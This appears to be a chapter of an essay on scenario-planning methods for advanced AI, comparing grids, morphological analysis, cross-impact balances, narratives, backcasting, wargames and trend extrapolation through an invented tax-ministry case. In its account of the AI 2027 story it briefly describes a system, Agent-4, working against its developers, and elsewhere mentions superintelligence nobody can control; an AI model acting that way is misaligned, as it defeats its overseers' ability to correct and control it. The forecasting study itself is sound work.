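The quickest way to build scenarios is to choose the two most important uncertainties, name the opposite ends of each, and draw them as crossing axes. Each of the four quarters becomes a scenario. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, trade unions and other groups, used this method in *The future of AI in the world of work* to look at working life in 2035. The axes were geopolitical tension and social acceptance of AI.

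| | High acceptance of AI | Low acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low tension | *Artificial Intelligence for all*: countries agree on minimum standards, workers help to design and audit the AI they use, and higher productivity helps to pay for pensions | *AI in spite of us*: companies use AI everywhere, most people distrust it, and governments use it to stop unrest before it spreads |
| High tension | *AI for us*: Europe builds its own AI, largely with public money and for defence; people work fewer hours for the same income and accept heavy surveillance | *AI for the few*: distrust and strict rules hold AI back, European firms retreat into low-tech production, and unemployment rises |

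The grid is useful mainly because it makes a team write a scenario for every quarter, including combinations it would otherwise overlook. Someone who assumed that public distrust keeps AI out of the workplace would not have thought of *AI in spite of us*, in which businesses adopt AI despite the distrust. Four scenarios are also easy to remember, and a group can draft them in a day or two.

The four scenarios differ in who develops AI and how widely Europeans use it, but none is defined by what the best systems can do. The tax ministry therefore couldn't use them to compare a future in which AI can audit a company unaided with one in which it can't.

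Other factors also vary with the axes. In both scenarios with high acceptance, employers and workers negotiate well and training is plentiful, whereas in both with low acceptance, employers and workers hardly talk to each other. So moving along the acceptance axis changes at least three things at once, and the set has no scenario for a country where strong unions negotiate skilfully and still oppose AI, as the ministry's own staff union might. Regulation also varies, from strict in *AI for the few* to loose in *AI in spite of us*, although it is on neither axis.

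A two-axis grid leaves much of each scenario to the writer. If nine yes-or-no factors matter and the axes fix two of them, each quarter of the grid still contains 2⁷, or 128, combinations of the other seven. The writer picks one, usually without recording why. Anyone judging a two-axis set can list everything that changes from one quarter to the next and check which changes follow from the axes.

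Two axes are enough when a team has one decision to make, two uncertainties outweigh the rest, and neither drives the other. If one does drive the other, at least one of the four scenarios will be hard to believe. Shell's planners in France began with a two-axis grid and got only simplistic strategies from it. Two axes are rarely enough for advanced AI as a whole, because capability, access, adoption, safety and world politics may all matter.

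### The UK's 32 combinations

Morphological analysis can handle many uncertain factors. The team lists the possible states of each factor, writes out all the combinations, and removes those that are inconsistent. It checks states in pairs, because if two states cannot coexist, it can remove every combination that contains both. With yes-or-no factors, each incompatible pair rules out a quarter of all combinations. Nine such factors need 144 pairwise checks, which is much less work than reading 512 combinations.

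The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used the method in 2023 for its first set of AI scenarios. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. The team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. Access, for example, ranged from a few big companies controlling AI to many small developers and open models. GO-Science admits that reducing each uncertainty to a range between two extremes is unrealistically simple, but it needed to do so to reach a manageable number of scenarios before restoring the detail.

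Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. The team checked each end against every other end and removed the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a diverse and interesting final set of five. More than 70 experts contributed to the whole project.

Such tests rest on judgments like theirs about which outcomes belong together. They thought highly capable AI would fit best with controlled access, weaker safety and low global cooperation, because large firms would drive the progress, safety work would lag behind, and countries might start an arms race. They also paired low capability with weaker safety, since many modest systems in many hands would be hard to regulate. They expected high cooperation to go with controlled access, better safety and wider use.

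These are judgements about which states fit together best, and states that fit less well can still both be true. Very capable AI, for example, does not make international cooperation impossible. A team can easily mistake a weaker fit for a contradiction and delete the combinations that would have surprised it. To prevent this, it can require a written reason why two states could not both be true by the end of the planning horizon, and keep the pair if nobody can supply one.

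Grouping 27 uncertainties into five axes also means that each axis combines several uncertainties. At the "higher use" end, AI is part of daily life, companies disclose when they use it, governments and businesses ask the public's opinion, and the public feels positive about AI. Yet in one of the five finished scenarios, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, companies use AI across much of the economy and the public is furious about it. This possibility belongs in the set, but combining the ends of the axes as defined could not have produced it. For a similar reason, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption when it revised the set in 2026.

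The vote also has a weakness, because voters tend to judge scenarios one at a time and may choose a set that lacks diversity. If six of the 13 candidates had been versions of an arms race, voters might have chosen several on their individual merits. Voters can avoid this by choosing between complete sets of five.

GO-Science deliberately included no largely favourable scenario and no new action by the UK government, because it wanted to give officials difficult conditions in which to test policies. The lack of a favourable scenario is therefore not evidence that a good outcome is unlikely.

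### From 512 combinations to five groups

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method on a larger scale and published its rules for removing combinations, so outsiders can check them. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It dropped some as upstream causes, such as a recession or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and others as downstream results, such as job losses. A tax ministry using these scenarios would therefore have to estimate the job losses in each one itself.

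Each of the nine parameters has a definition that someone could later check against events. Automated AI research, for example, counts as "yes" if AI agents can make the whole AI research and development process at least three times faster. The others concern useful AI agents, guardrails against misuse, alignment (a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work), the US lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download), a state-backed race between the US and China, and a global safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre then applied four rules.

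| What the rule removes | The centre's reason | Share removed by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no alignment method | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker | 1/4 |
| A front-runner, a narrow US lead and no global agreement | The two leads can't both hold while companies lead AI development | 1/8 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Policymakers have more need of scenarios with misuse | 1/4 |
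| A US-China race without automated AI research | Governments would not make AI a top security priority without it | 1/4 |

The rules fall into separate groups, so the number of combinations that remain can be found by multiplying the number left in each group. No rule involves useful AI agents, so both answers remain possible. Automated research, alignment and the race make eight combinations. All four with automated research remain, but without it the only one left is alignment solved and no race, for a total of five. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also make eight, and the second rule removes one, leaving seven. Open-weight models and guardrails make four, of which three remain. This leaves 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210 combinations.

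The published rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210. The centre's staff then grouped the rest by similarity, identified the scenarios they considered essential, and arrived at ten initial narratives. The finished set has five groups, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, some with more than one ending. The staff therefore relied on judgement to get from 210 combinations to five groups. For example, 24 of the 210 combinations match the centre's description of a typical route to conflict, which combines automated AI research, a narrow US lead and no treaty. The staff gave a variation its own scenario only if they thought it would change what the scenario meant for a decision.

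The rules also involve more judgement than the arithmetic suggests. The rule on racing is a questionable prediction about governments, as the United States began the Manhattan Project before anyone had built an atomic bomb. The rule on open-weight models removes futures that the centre calls plausible, because the centre finds them less useful. The alignment rule has the odd side effect that, in every remaining combination without automated AI research, someone already knows how to align AI that is too advanced for people to assess. Ignoring alignment in those cases would have been clearer.

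The wording of the open-weights rule appears to be reversed. The centre explains that it left out futures with powerful open models but *without* large-scale misuse. However, the settings printed beside this explanation are open-weight models "yes" and guardrails "no", the combination where misuse is most likely. Applying the printed settings would remove the futures that the centre wanted to keep, although the total would still be 210 because both versions remove a quarter of the combinations.

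The explanation of the front-runner rule contains a similar error. It describes a narrow US lead as at least one year, but the centre defines it as less than one year. The rule makes sense only with the centre's definition, since an American company that is a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. Read literally, though, that definition also covers cases where the US is behind China. The rule then excludes the future in which a Chinese company leads the world by a year and there is no global agreement, which European planners might well want to consider.

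Feedback from 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, led to further changes in the scenarios. In the first drafts, the arms race always led to acute conflict. After some reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, the centre gave the arms race scenarios two possible endings. None of the nine parameters distinguishes between those endings.

Morphological analysis is worth the effort when four to ten uncertainties matter and the team will have to defend its choices to people who did not take part. Critics can dispute a specific rule for excluding combinations, which they cannot do when a workshop simply presents the scenarios it prefers. But the method only rules out combinations and gives no basis for choosing among the 210 that remain.

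### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balances in 2006. The method is stricter because it considers how the parts of a scenario influence one another. It keeps a combination of parts only if each part is the outcome that the others together favour.

The team first scores how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of the others, usually from −3 to +3. Godet's influence-dependence matrix records only the strength of each effect, but these scores also show whether the effect promotes or hinders. In the invented example below, each factor has two states, and whatever promotes one hinders the other equally. Slow capability, for instance, scores +2 for limited adoption and therefore −2 for broad adoption.

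| State | Effect on capability | Effect on adoption | Effect on global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | – | Limited +2 | Accord +1 |
| Fast capability | – | Broad +2 | Rivalry +2 |
| Limited adoption | Slow +1 | – | None |
| Broad adoption | Fast +1 | – | Accord +1 |
| Rivalry | Fast +2 | Limited +1 | – |
| Accord | Slow +1 | Broad +1 | – |

Each score needs a reason. In this example, rivalry speeds up capability because governments pay for research, and limits adoption because they keep out foreign systems. An accord slows capability a little through agreed limits and encourages adoption through common standards. Two of the scores agree in direction with GO-Science's experts, who thought that very capable AI could start an arms race and that cooperation would build public trust and so encourage use.

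Suppose AI capability advances quickly, adoption is broad and countries have reached an accord. To check whether the accord fits the other two conditions, the team adds up their effects on it. Broad adoption contributes +1 and fast capability growth contributes −2, for a total of −1. The same conditions give rivalry +1. Since they favour rivalry over the accord, the combination fails. A morphological analysis would probably have kept it, since no two of its parts contradict each other.

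The next table repeats the calculation for all eight combinations. Each cell shows which state the other two factors favour and by how much. A combination is consistent if each of its three states is favoured or tied.

| Combination | Capability | Adoption | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, limited, rivalry | Fast +1 | Limited +3 | Accord +1 | Fails |
| Slow, limited, accord | Slow +2 | Limited +1 | Accord +1 | Consistent |
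| Slow, broad, rivalry | Fast +3 | Limited +3 | Accord +2 | Fails |
| Slow, broad, accord | Tie | Limited +1 | Accord +2 | Fails |
| Fast, limited, rivalry | Fast +1 | Broad +1 | Rivalry +2 | Fails |
| Fast, limited, accord | Slow +2 | Broad +3 | Rivalry +2 | Fails |
| Fast, broad, rivalry | Fast +3 | Broad +1 | Rivalry +1 | Consistent |
| Fast, broad, accord | Tie | Broad +3 | Rivalry +1 | Fails |

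Two combinations remain. In one, AI improves slowly, few organisations rely on it, and countries find it easy to agree. In the other, AI improves quickly and spreads widely while the great powers compete. Both scenarios are conventional and follow directly from the scores. The table is more useful for showing which assumptions they depend on.

Suppose an expert argues that rapid progress would frighten governments into talks, and changes fast capability's effect on rivalry from +2 to −1. The scores for cooperation now favour an accord when capability is fast and adoption is broad, so the second surviving scenario becomes fast, broad, accord. The scores for capability are tied in that scenario, which is enough to pass. This one change removes rivalry from the set. If the expert had chosen +1, both versions would have survived. Reasonable people could easily differ by one point, so a team should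 vary each doubtful score and report which scenarios appear or disappear.

The same check is useful for the assumption in the UK's 2026 scenarios that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The Government Office for Science reasons that more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. But it acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access is tightly restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. In the invented table, fast capability gives broad adoption +2, and no consistent scenario combines fast capability with limited adoption. Lowering that score to +1, with the other original scores unchanged, makes the combination of fast capability, limited adoption and rivalry consistent too. Whether planners consider this future can therefore depend on how strongly the person scoring the table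 believes that capability leads to adoption.

Combinations that fail the consistency check may still be worth studying. In the original table, "slow, limited, rivalry" is unstable and could change in two ways. If research money arrives first, capability growth speeds up, adoption follows, and the world ends up at "fast, broad, rivalry". If diplomats succeed first, it ends up at "slow, limited, accord". These two consistent scenarios are stable, but the world could easily be somewhere between them in 2030, or even in 2040. Abdelwahed and colleagues make a related criticism, that both this method and morphological analysis produce end states without the events that lead to them.

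Cross-impact balances suit problems whose factors strongly affect one another, provided the team has the time and expertise to argue about the scores. Three two-state factors need 12 scores, and nine need 144. Software can add up the scores, but people still have to justify them. If most of the 144 would be guesses, a morphological analysis with a few well-argued rules is a more honest choice.

### Varying AI progress alone

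The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) takes a much simpler approach. Its four scenarios vary only the progress of AI, and it assigns them no probabilities. In *Progress Stalls*, AI in 2030 does much the same as in 2025, with a lot of help from people. In *Progress Slows*, it handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In *Progress Continues*, it does many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In *Progress Accelerates*, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

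The four scenarios work well as a common starting point because politics and adoption do not define them. A health ministry and a tax ministry can use the same scenarios and add the factors that matter to each. The main scenarios assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, and eight variants relax that assumption. In one variant of *Progress Stalls*, AI gets better at narrow problems such as mathematics but does not reliably complete longer tasks. The tax ministry could use such a system to check a calculation but not to run an audit.

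But *Progress Stalls* could have different causes, with very different effects on a ministry. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI might reach technical limits while investment stays high and the public welcomes it. Alternatively, public caution could halt both development and adoption. In the first case, offices would keep finding uses for the systems they already have, and the ministry might need fewer clerks in 2030. In the second, it might have to remove systems it has bought. Both cases fall under the same OECD scenario, so testing a plan against the four OECD scenarios mainly tests it against the pace of AI progress.

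The lower end of the range also went out of date quickly. Using information available up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues gave AI in *Progress Stalls* a task horizon of four hours for software engineering in mid-2030, at a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The office warns that it doesn't imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. A plateau is still possible, but it would now have to start from a higher level. Planners who borrow a set like this one should check its lowest scenario first, because an improving technology will overtake that one soonest.

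### Choosing scenarios that differ

Even a careful analysis leaves more candidate scenarios than anyone can use, and choosing the most likely ones would give several versions of the same expectation. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead use a computer program, Polyscene, to choose scenarios that differ from each other. An analyst describes the present situation, the events that could occur, the conditions for each event and the aims of those involved. They also name the drivers, which are the factors whose final state distinguishes one scenario from another. The program looks for every ending that a short chain of events could reach and returns one story for each. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar ones.

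The running example is a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis with two drivers, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether there is a war. In one story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. The program rejects a longer version in which the cartel then splits while the embargo continues, because the analyst has specified that an embargo requires a united cartel. It also rejects a story that ends with the war and the resupply, because the importing country can still buy as much oil as before and an oil company would learn nothing useful from the story.

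A larger test started from six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of war and peace. Across the eight scenarios the program returned, five of the 15 pairs went to war. Those five included all three pairs between which war actually broke out by 1 January 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. The result is less impressive than this comparison makes it look, because wars mostly happen between countries that are already hostile to each other, and because whoever chooses the countries and writes the rules in 2026 knows which wars took place. A second test, on shipping routes, produced the Suez Canal blockage of 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

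The tax ministry would be unwise to copy two of the program's rules. To count as challenging, a scenario must end differently from what the organisation expects, so the expected future never appears, even though the ministry's plan has to work in that future too. The program also treats two stories with the same ending as one scenario, but the ministry would care a great deal whether AI could audit companies by 2029 or only by 2039.

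The ministry can choose for difference by hand. Suppose it has three uncertainties left. By 2033, AI either can or can't audit an ordinary company. The official who signs a penalty either has to examine the case or just approves what the software recommends. And the ministry either can choose among several AI suppliers or depends on one. That makes eight combinations, and these four form a good set:

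| Scenario | Can AI audit? | What the signature means | Suppliers | What happens to the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hands | No | A real check | Several | The ministry needs about as many as today and struggles to replace those who retire |
| Rubber stamp | No | A formality | One | It trains too few, then needs experienced people to redo thousands of wrongful penalties |
| Second signature | Yes | A real check | One | It needs fewer, but each must be able to challenge the software's reasoning |
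| Empty desks | Yes | A formality | Several | Most of those hired in 2027 have no audits to do by 2040 |

Any two of these scenarios differ in exactly two of the three factors. For any two factors, the set includes every combination of their values. Capable AI appears with both real and token checks, for example, and each kind of check appears with both one supplier and several. A two-axis grid of capability and checks would also give four scenarios, but the writer would choose the number of suppliers by instinct, perhaps using the same number in every scenario. If one of the four scenarios turns out to be incoherent, the ministry can start from the other four combinations of the three factors, which have the same properties.

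Adding scenarios reduces the contrast between them. With five two-ended factors, as in the UK's first set, a team can choose four combinations so that any two differ in at least three factors. If it chooses five, at least one pair will agree on three or more. A fifth scenario can still be worth having, but it should include something the first four lack.

Counting the factors on which scenarios differ treats every factor as equally important, which is seldom true. Two scenarios might differ in world politics, chip supply and market structure but require the same number of trainee inspectors, so a recruitment plan needs only one of them. Two others might differ only in what a signature means, yet call for opposite decisions. Before writing any scenario in full, the ministry should therefore note how many people each candidate scenario would require, with what skills and by when. If two scenarios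 have the same staffing needs, it can replace one with a combination of factors it had left out.

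## Writing one path in detail and playing it out with people

The tax ministry's four scenarios describe where it could end up, but not how it would get there. Before the ministry can reach "Second signature", in which officials really check the work of capable audit software, someone has to buy the software, train the officials and settle disputes with the staff union. Planners can find out whether those events fit together by writing one path year by year or asking people to play it out.

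### One year at a time

Planners describe the present and write an account of the next year. They then treat that year as having happened, ask what each actor would do next, and use the answers to write the following year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, used this procedure for AI in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which covers 2022 to 2026. He spent a couple of hours starting it at a workshop, and later told the writer Jasmine Sun that finishing it took roughly two months of half-time work. He argued that most stories are written backwards, because the author chooses an ending and arranges events to reach it. Writing forwards makes each year depend on the one before. In his 2025, AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts do. In his 2026, companies use the same technology to build assistants that do paid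 work. A reader who doubts the first development can see which later one would need a different cause.

Kokotajlo admitted that he kept several events that seemed implausible because he could not think of better ones, and he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. Events did diverge from it in places, but several of his main predictions came true.

The ministry can write "Second signature" in the same way. In 2028 it buys software that audits restaurants and small shops. In 2029 managers stop giving those audits to trainees, because the software does them more cheaply. By 2033 the software can audit an ordinary company, and the ministry needs inspectors who can challenge the software's reasoning. But the people it hired in 2029 never did the simple audits on which earlier inspectors learned the job. The scenario depends on skilled inspectors, but the most natural path to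 it removes the work that trains them. The table of four scenarios did not show this problem.

### How *AI 2027* combined trends, experts and games

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, applies the method on a larger scale. Kokotajlo and three co-authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the story and wrote it again.

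*AI 2027* based much of its story up to the end of 2026 on past trends in computing power, algorithms and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. To estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that codes better, faster and more cheaply than an AI company's best engineer, the co-authors projected scores on a set of seven engineering tasks along an S-shaped curve. Inference Magazine's review objected that this curve drew on work with older models, and considered the resulting date of March 2027 too early.

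From 2027 onwards in the story, AI speeds up AI research, so the co-authors could not rely on past trends alone. They estimated how long people would need to reach each new milestone without AI, then adjusted for AI's help. If people would need three years and AI makes the work ten times as fast, the step takes less than four months. The co-authors also allowed for bottlenecks. In June 2027, AI makes research on algorithms ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because half of that progress comes from computing power, which still grows at its normal rate.

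By this estimate, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The AI Futures Project considered it plausible that the developments it placed in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story's monthly headings are therefore far more precise than the estimates behind them. The co-authors' forecasts had 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

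More than 100 people commented on drafts of the story, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. About 25 simulation games also informed it. The games mattered most for questions where trends were no help, such as what a government would do if it learned that a company had a dangerous system.

The story branches in October 2027. The leading American company relies on a system called Agent-4 for its research, and a newspaper publishes a leaked memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers. A new committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one ending the race continues, and in the other the committee slows down.

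The co-authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would be most likely to leave people in control from the same starting point. Readers should not take the two endings as equally likely, or as a full set of contrasting scenarios like those of the Centre for Future Generations. Both assume the same very fast progress until October 2027, so the tax ministry could not use either to find out whether its plan would fail if AI stalled in 2028.

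### Backcasting: starting from the end

Backcasting starts with a future that an organisation wants and works backwards to the present, asking at each step what must already be in place. John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named the method in 1982. He wanted to help governments choose between energy futures, which demand forecasts could not do. Kokotajlo's objection to stories written backwards does not apply to backcasting, because the ending is a goal rather than a prediction.

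Suppose the ministry wants every taxpayer in 2040 to be able to have a competent person examine a penalty. It will need 1,500 inspectors with at least eight years' experience in addition to those already on staff, so the last of them must start by 2032. The ministry plans to admit 400 trainees a year from 2027 to 2030. Because 5% leave each year, about 890 of them will still be there in 2040. Two more intakes of the same size would bring the total to about 1,400. To reach 1,500, the ministry would have to admit almost 430 a year from 2027 through 2032.

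The trainees must also learn on real cases. If software takes over the simple audits in 2029, the ministry has to reserve some for trainees before then. To meet the goal for 2040, it therefore needs a clause allowing this in the contract it signs in 2028, two years from now.

A forward narrative is poorly suited to finding such deadlines because it follows what the ministry is likely to do and ends wherever that leads. If it misses the goal, the ministry learns that one path fails, but not the last date on which a different decision would have helped. Backcasting can also show that a goal is out of reach because a necessary step should have begun years ago.

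The nearest example for advanced AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends a path on which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. While planning it, the writers wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, many of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* reports that this changed the group's policy priorities. Most of the path reads forwards, but this correction was effectively backcasting.

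A backcast gives no reason to think that anyone will take the steps it lists. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls *AI 2040* a wish list, but its writers also tried to keep it plausible enough to aim for. Readers may therefore not know whether an event is there because the writers want it or because they think it is unavoidable. The ministry can avoid this confusion by marking each step as something it would choose, something it expects, or something it needs from others.

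### Giving the roles to different people

A person writing a narrative alone has to decide what every actor does. In a simulation game, different people play the actors, and each pursues that actor's goals. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped design crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, an opponent can think of those things.

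The AI Futures Project's own game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this date because it considers the situation the last one in the story that is close to a robust prediction. The project's *About Us* page describes more than 30 runs, whose players included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs ended with superintelligence. In some, governments did little and left power to the leading company. Every run had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to a world war.

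Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues developed Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a game with firmer rules in 2019. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years observed that races between the teams were destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Because the game is about a race, its rules may have produced some of these patterns. The difficulty of keeping agreements is more informative, because players had to discover for themselves how to make and break them.

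RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a format RAND developed in the 1990s for nuclear proliferation and attacks on computer networks. Participants act as senior officials advising on a future crisis. In the classic version, they respond to the crisis as it unfolds, then deal with its aftermath, and finally return to the present to decide what the government should do to prevent or prepare for it. Much like backcasting, this last step works back from an imagined future to a plan for the present, but the future is one the players want to avoid.

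Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 that was closer to a structured discussion. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry considered five scenarios for 2030. In the first, AI stalls. In the second, advanced AI short of AGI leaves society dependent on vulnerable systems. The other three involve superintelligence. In one of these, there are several superintelligent systems that people can control, in another there is a single system that people can control, and in the remaining one there is at least one that nobody can control.

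The suggested responses differ sharply. If AI stalls, the government should promote its use and strengthen cyber defences. In the second scenario it has to manage disruption, and participants proposed limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, countries should cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. The main conclusion was that governments should prepare now for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected dangers, so the fact that three of the five include superintelligence is not evidence that it is likely. This kind of discussion can compare policies across futures, but a game gives more opportunity to discover how a rival would respond to them.

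The tax ministry could run its own game in an afternoon. The game might start in the year 2033 of the "Second signature" scenario, with people playing the ministry, the staff union, the software supplier, a large company's tax department, a judge and a newspaper editor. Suppose the person playing the tax department uses AI to file 200,000 appeals in one year, because each costs almost nothing to write. If an official needs two hours to examine an appeal properly, the ministry would need about 240 more full-time officials. The ministry could instead start signing without reading, which would turn "Second signature" into something closer to "Empty desks". Its planners had thought about using AI to audit companies, but much less about companies using AI against the ministry.

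A game that produces such a move shows that the move is possible and worth checking, but not how often it would happen. Suppose the AI Futures Project had run exactly 30 games and 3 had ended in world war. Even if those games were a random sample of possible futures, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. They are not a random sample, because each begins with a superhuman coder and a theft, the rules determine what players can do, and a congressional aide playing the president faces no real consequences for starting a war. Running 3,000 games would narrow the range but would not correct these problems.

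The AI Futures Project values its game partly because each player pursues the aims of an assigned role, which prevents stories where a rival conveniently does nothing. But this can mislead planners, because real governments sometimes fail to act in their own interest, through ignorance or poor coordination. If planners record the reasons for each move, they can check later whether the real actor would have shared them.

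### Why detail makes a path too convincing

If the ministry's path to "Second signature" has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole path is about 11% likely (0.8¹⁰). For the whole path to be 50% likely, each step would need to be about 93% likely.

Few readers do this multiplication. A longer story often seems more believable, because each event supplies a cause for the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In an experiment they reported in 1983, they asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries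 would break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but both events together could not be more likely than the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. When they asked how many of 100 people had a certain combination of traits, rather than what percentage did, the share of respondents who made the error fell from about two thirds to about a quarter. A planning team can likewise ask in how many of 100 futures starting from today the ministry signs this contract, and in how many of those the union accepts it. The remedy may work less well for futures because, unlike people, they can't be counted.

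In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which he asked people to work through possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. As they considered more specific ways each future might come about, they gave many of the futures higher probabilities, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts he called foxes, who were usually the better forecasters. They were good at seeing how almost anything could happen, so they gave too much weight to too many possibilities.

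The ministry might see the same thing. Before anyone writes a story, its team gives the four scenarios probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. After working through each in detail, it gives them 40%, 35%, 35% and 30%, a total of 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but the new proportions may still reflect which story was most vivid, and they leave no room for a future that nobody described. If the team had written only one story, it would have had no total to check, so the inflation would have gone unnoticed.

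Good prose adds to the problem. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, which helped people finish it but did not make its events more likely. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) had already warned policymakers about anchoring on particular fictional scenarios and about the unstated assumptions such stories can carry. It recommended making ideas from fiction explicit and seeking contributions from experts.

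### The case for a single path

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It acknowledges that a writer can gloss over confusing parts of a story and still become more confident in it, and that events seem more likely once someone has imagined them in detail. Doubt is also hard to express in a story, since a narrator can hardly say that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". The group calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of the method.

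The argument for writing one path in detail is that it exposes gaps in reasoning that are easy to miss in abstract arguments. One exercise is for anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. Someone who wants the United States to reach AGI a year before China must then say what the United States would do with that year while China races to catch up. Someone who wants to retrain displaced office workers must say which jobs they would move to, and how long it would take AI to learn those jobs as well. Forecasting when AGI will arrive, even with perfect calibration, doesn't require answering either question.

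This defence is convincing within its limits. Writing out a path exposed the missing verification technology in *AI 2040* and, in the ministry's invented case, the missing training for inspectors, and neither discovery depended on the path being likely. An 11% path can also contain sound steps. If the ten steps were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least eight of them would happen, although in practice one failure often prevents several later events. But this doesn't answer Tetlock, whose experiments concern what happens when people use stories to judge probabilities. A planner can accept both arguments by using the path to look for faults in a plan and getting the probabilities elsewhere, preferably from people who estimate them before reading the story.

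The search for faults is also one-sided. The AI Futures Project says that a plausible story in which a policy works is not enough to recommend the policy. The policy should also work in many other plausible futures, and whoever wrote the first path may not be the best person to imagine them. After publishing *AI 2027*, the group offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, and at least one reader started from the story to write a more optimistic timeline. The ministry could ask its sharpest internal critic to find the first step of "Second signature" that seems wrong and write a different path from there.

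## Extrapolating trends, and how far they reach

In "Second signature", AI software can audit an ordinary company by 2033. The tax ministry's planners picked that year because their story needed a date. They can extrapolate a trend to check whether 2033 is early or late compared with the measured pace of AI progress, and to estimate how far off the date could be.

### From a record to a doubling time

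An extrapolation starts with a measure that people have recorded in much the same way for several years. For AI, this is often the task horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The estimated horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as an application of item-response theory, which examiners use to place pupils and questions on a single scale. METR's scale is human time, so even readers who know nothing about AI tests can understand a figure like "12 hours".

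The planner then takes the logarithm of each value. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its logarithm rises in a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. In base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year. The Government Office for Science reports task horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so each doubling took about 93 days. With more than two points, the planner fits the line that passes closest to all of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days from the line fitted to models from 2024 onwards.

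To find when the measure will reach a target, the planner divides the target by today's value, works out how many doublings that is, and multiplies by the doubling time. This gives a single date, which needs an error range to be useful for planning. The further away the date is, the wider the range should be.

### How the error widens

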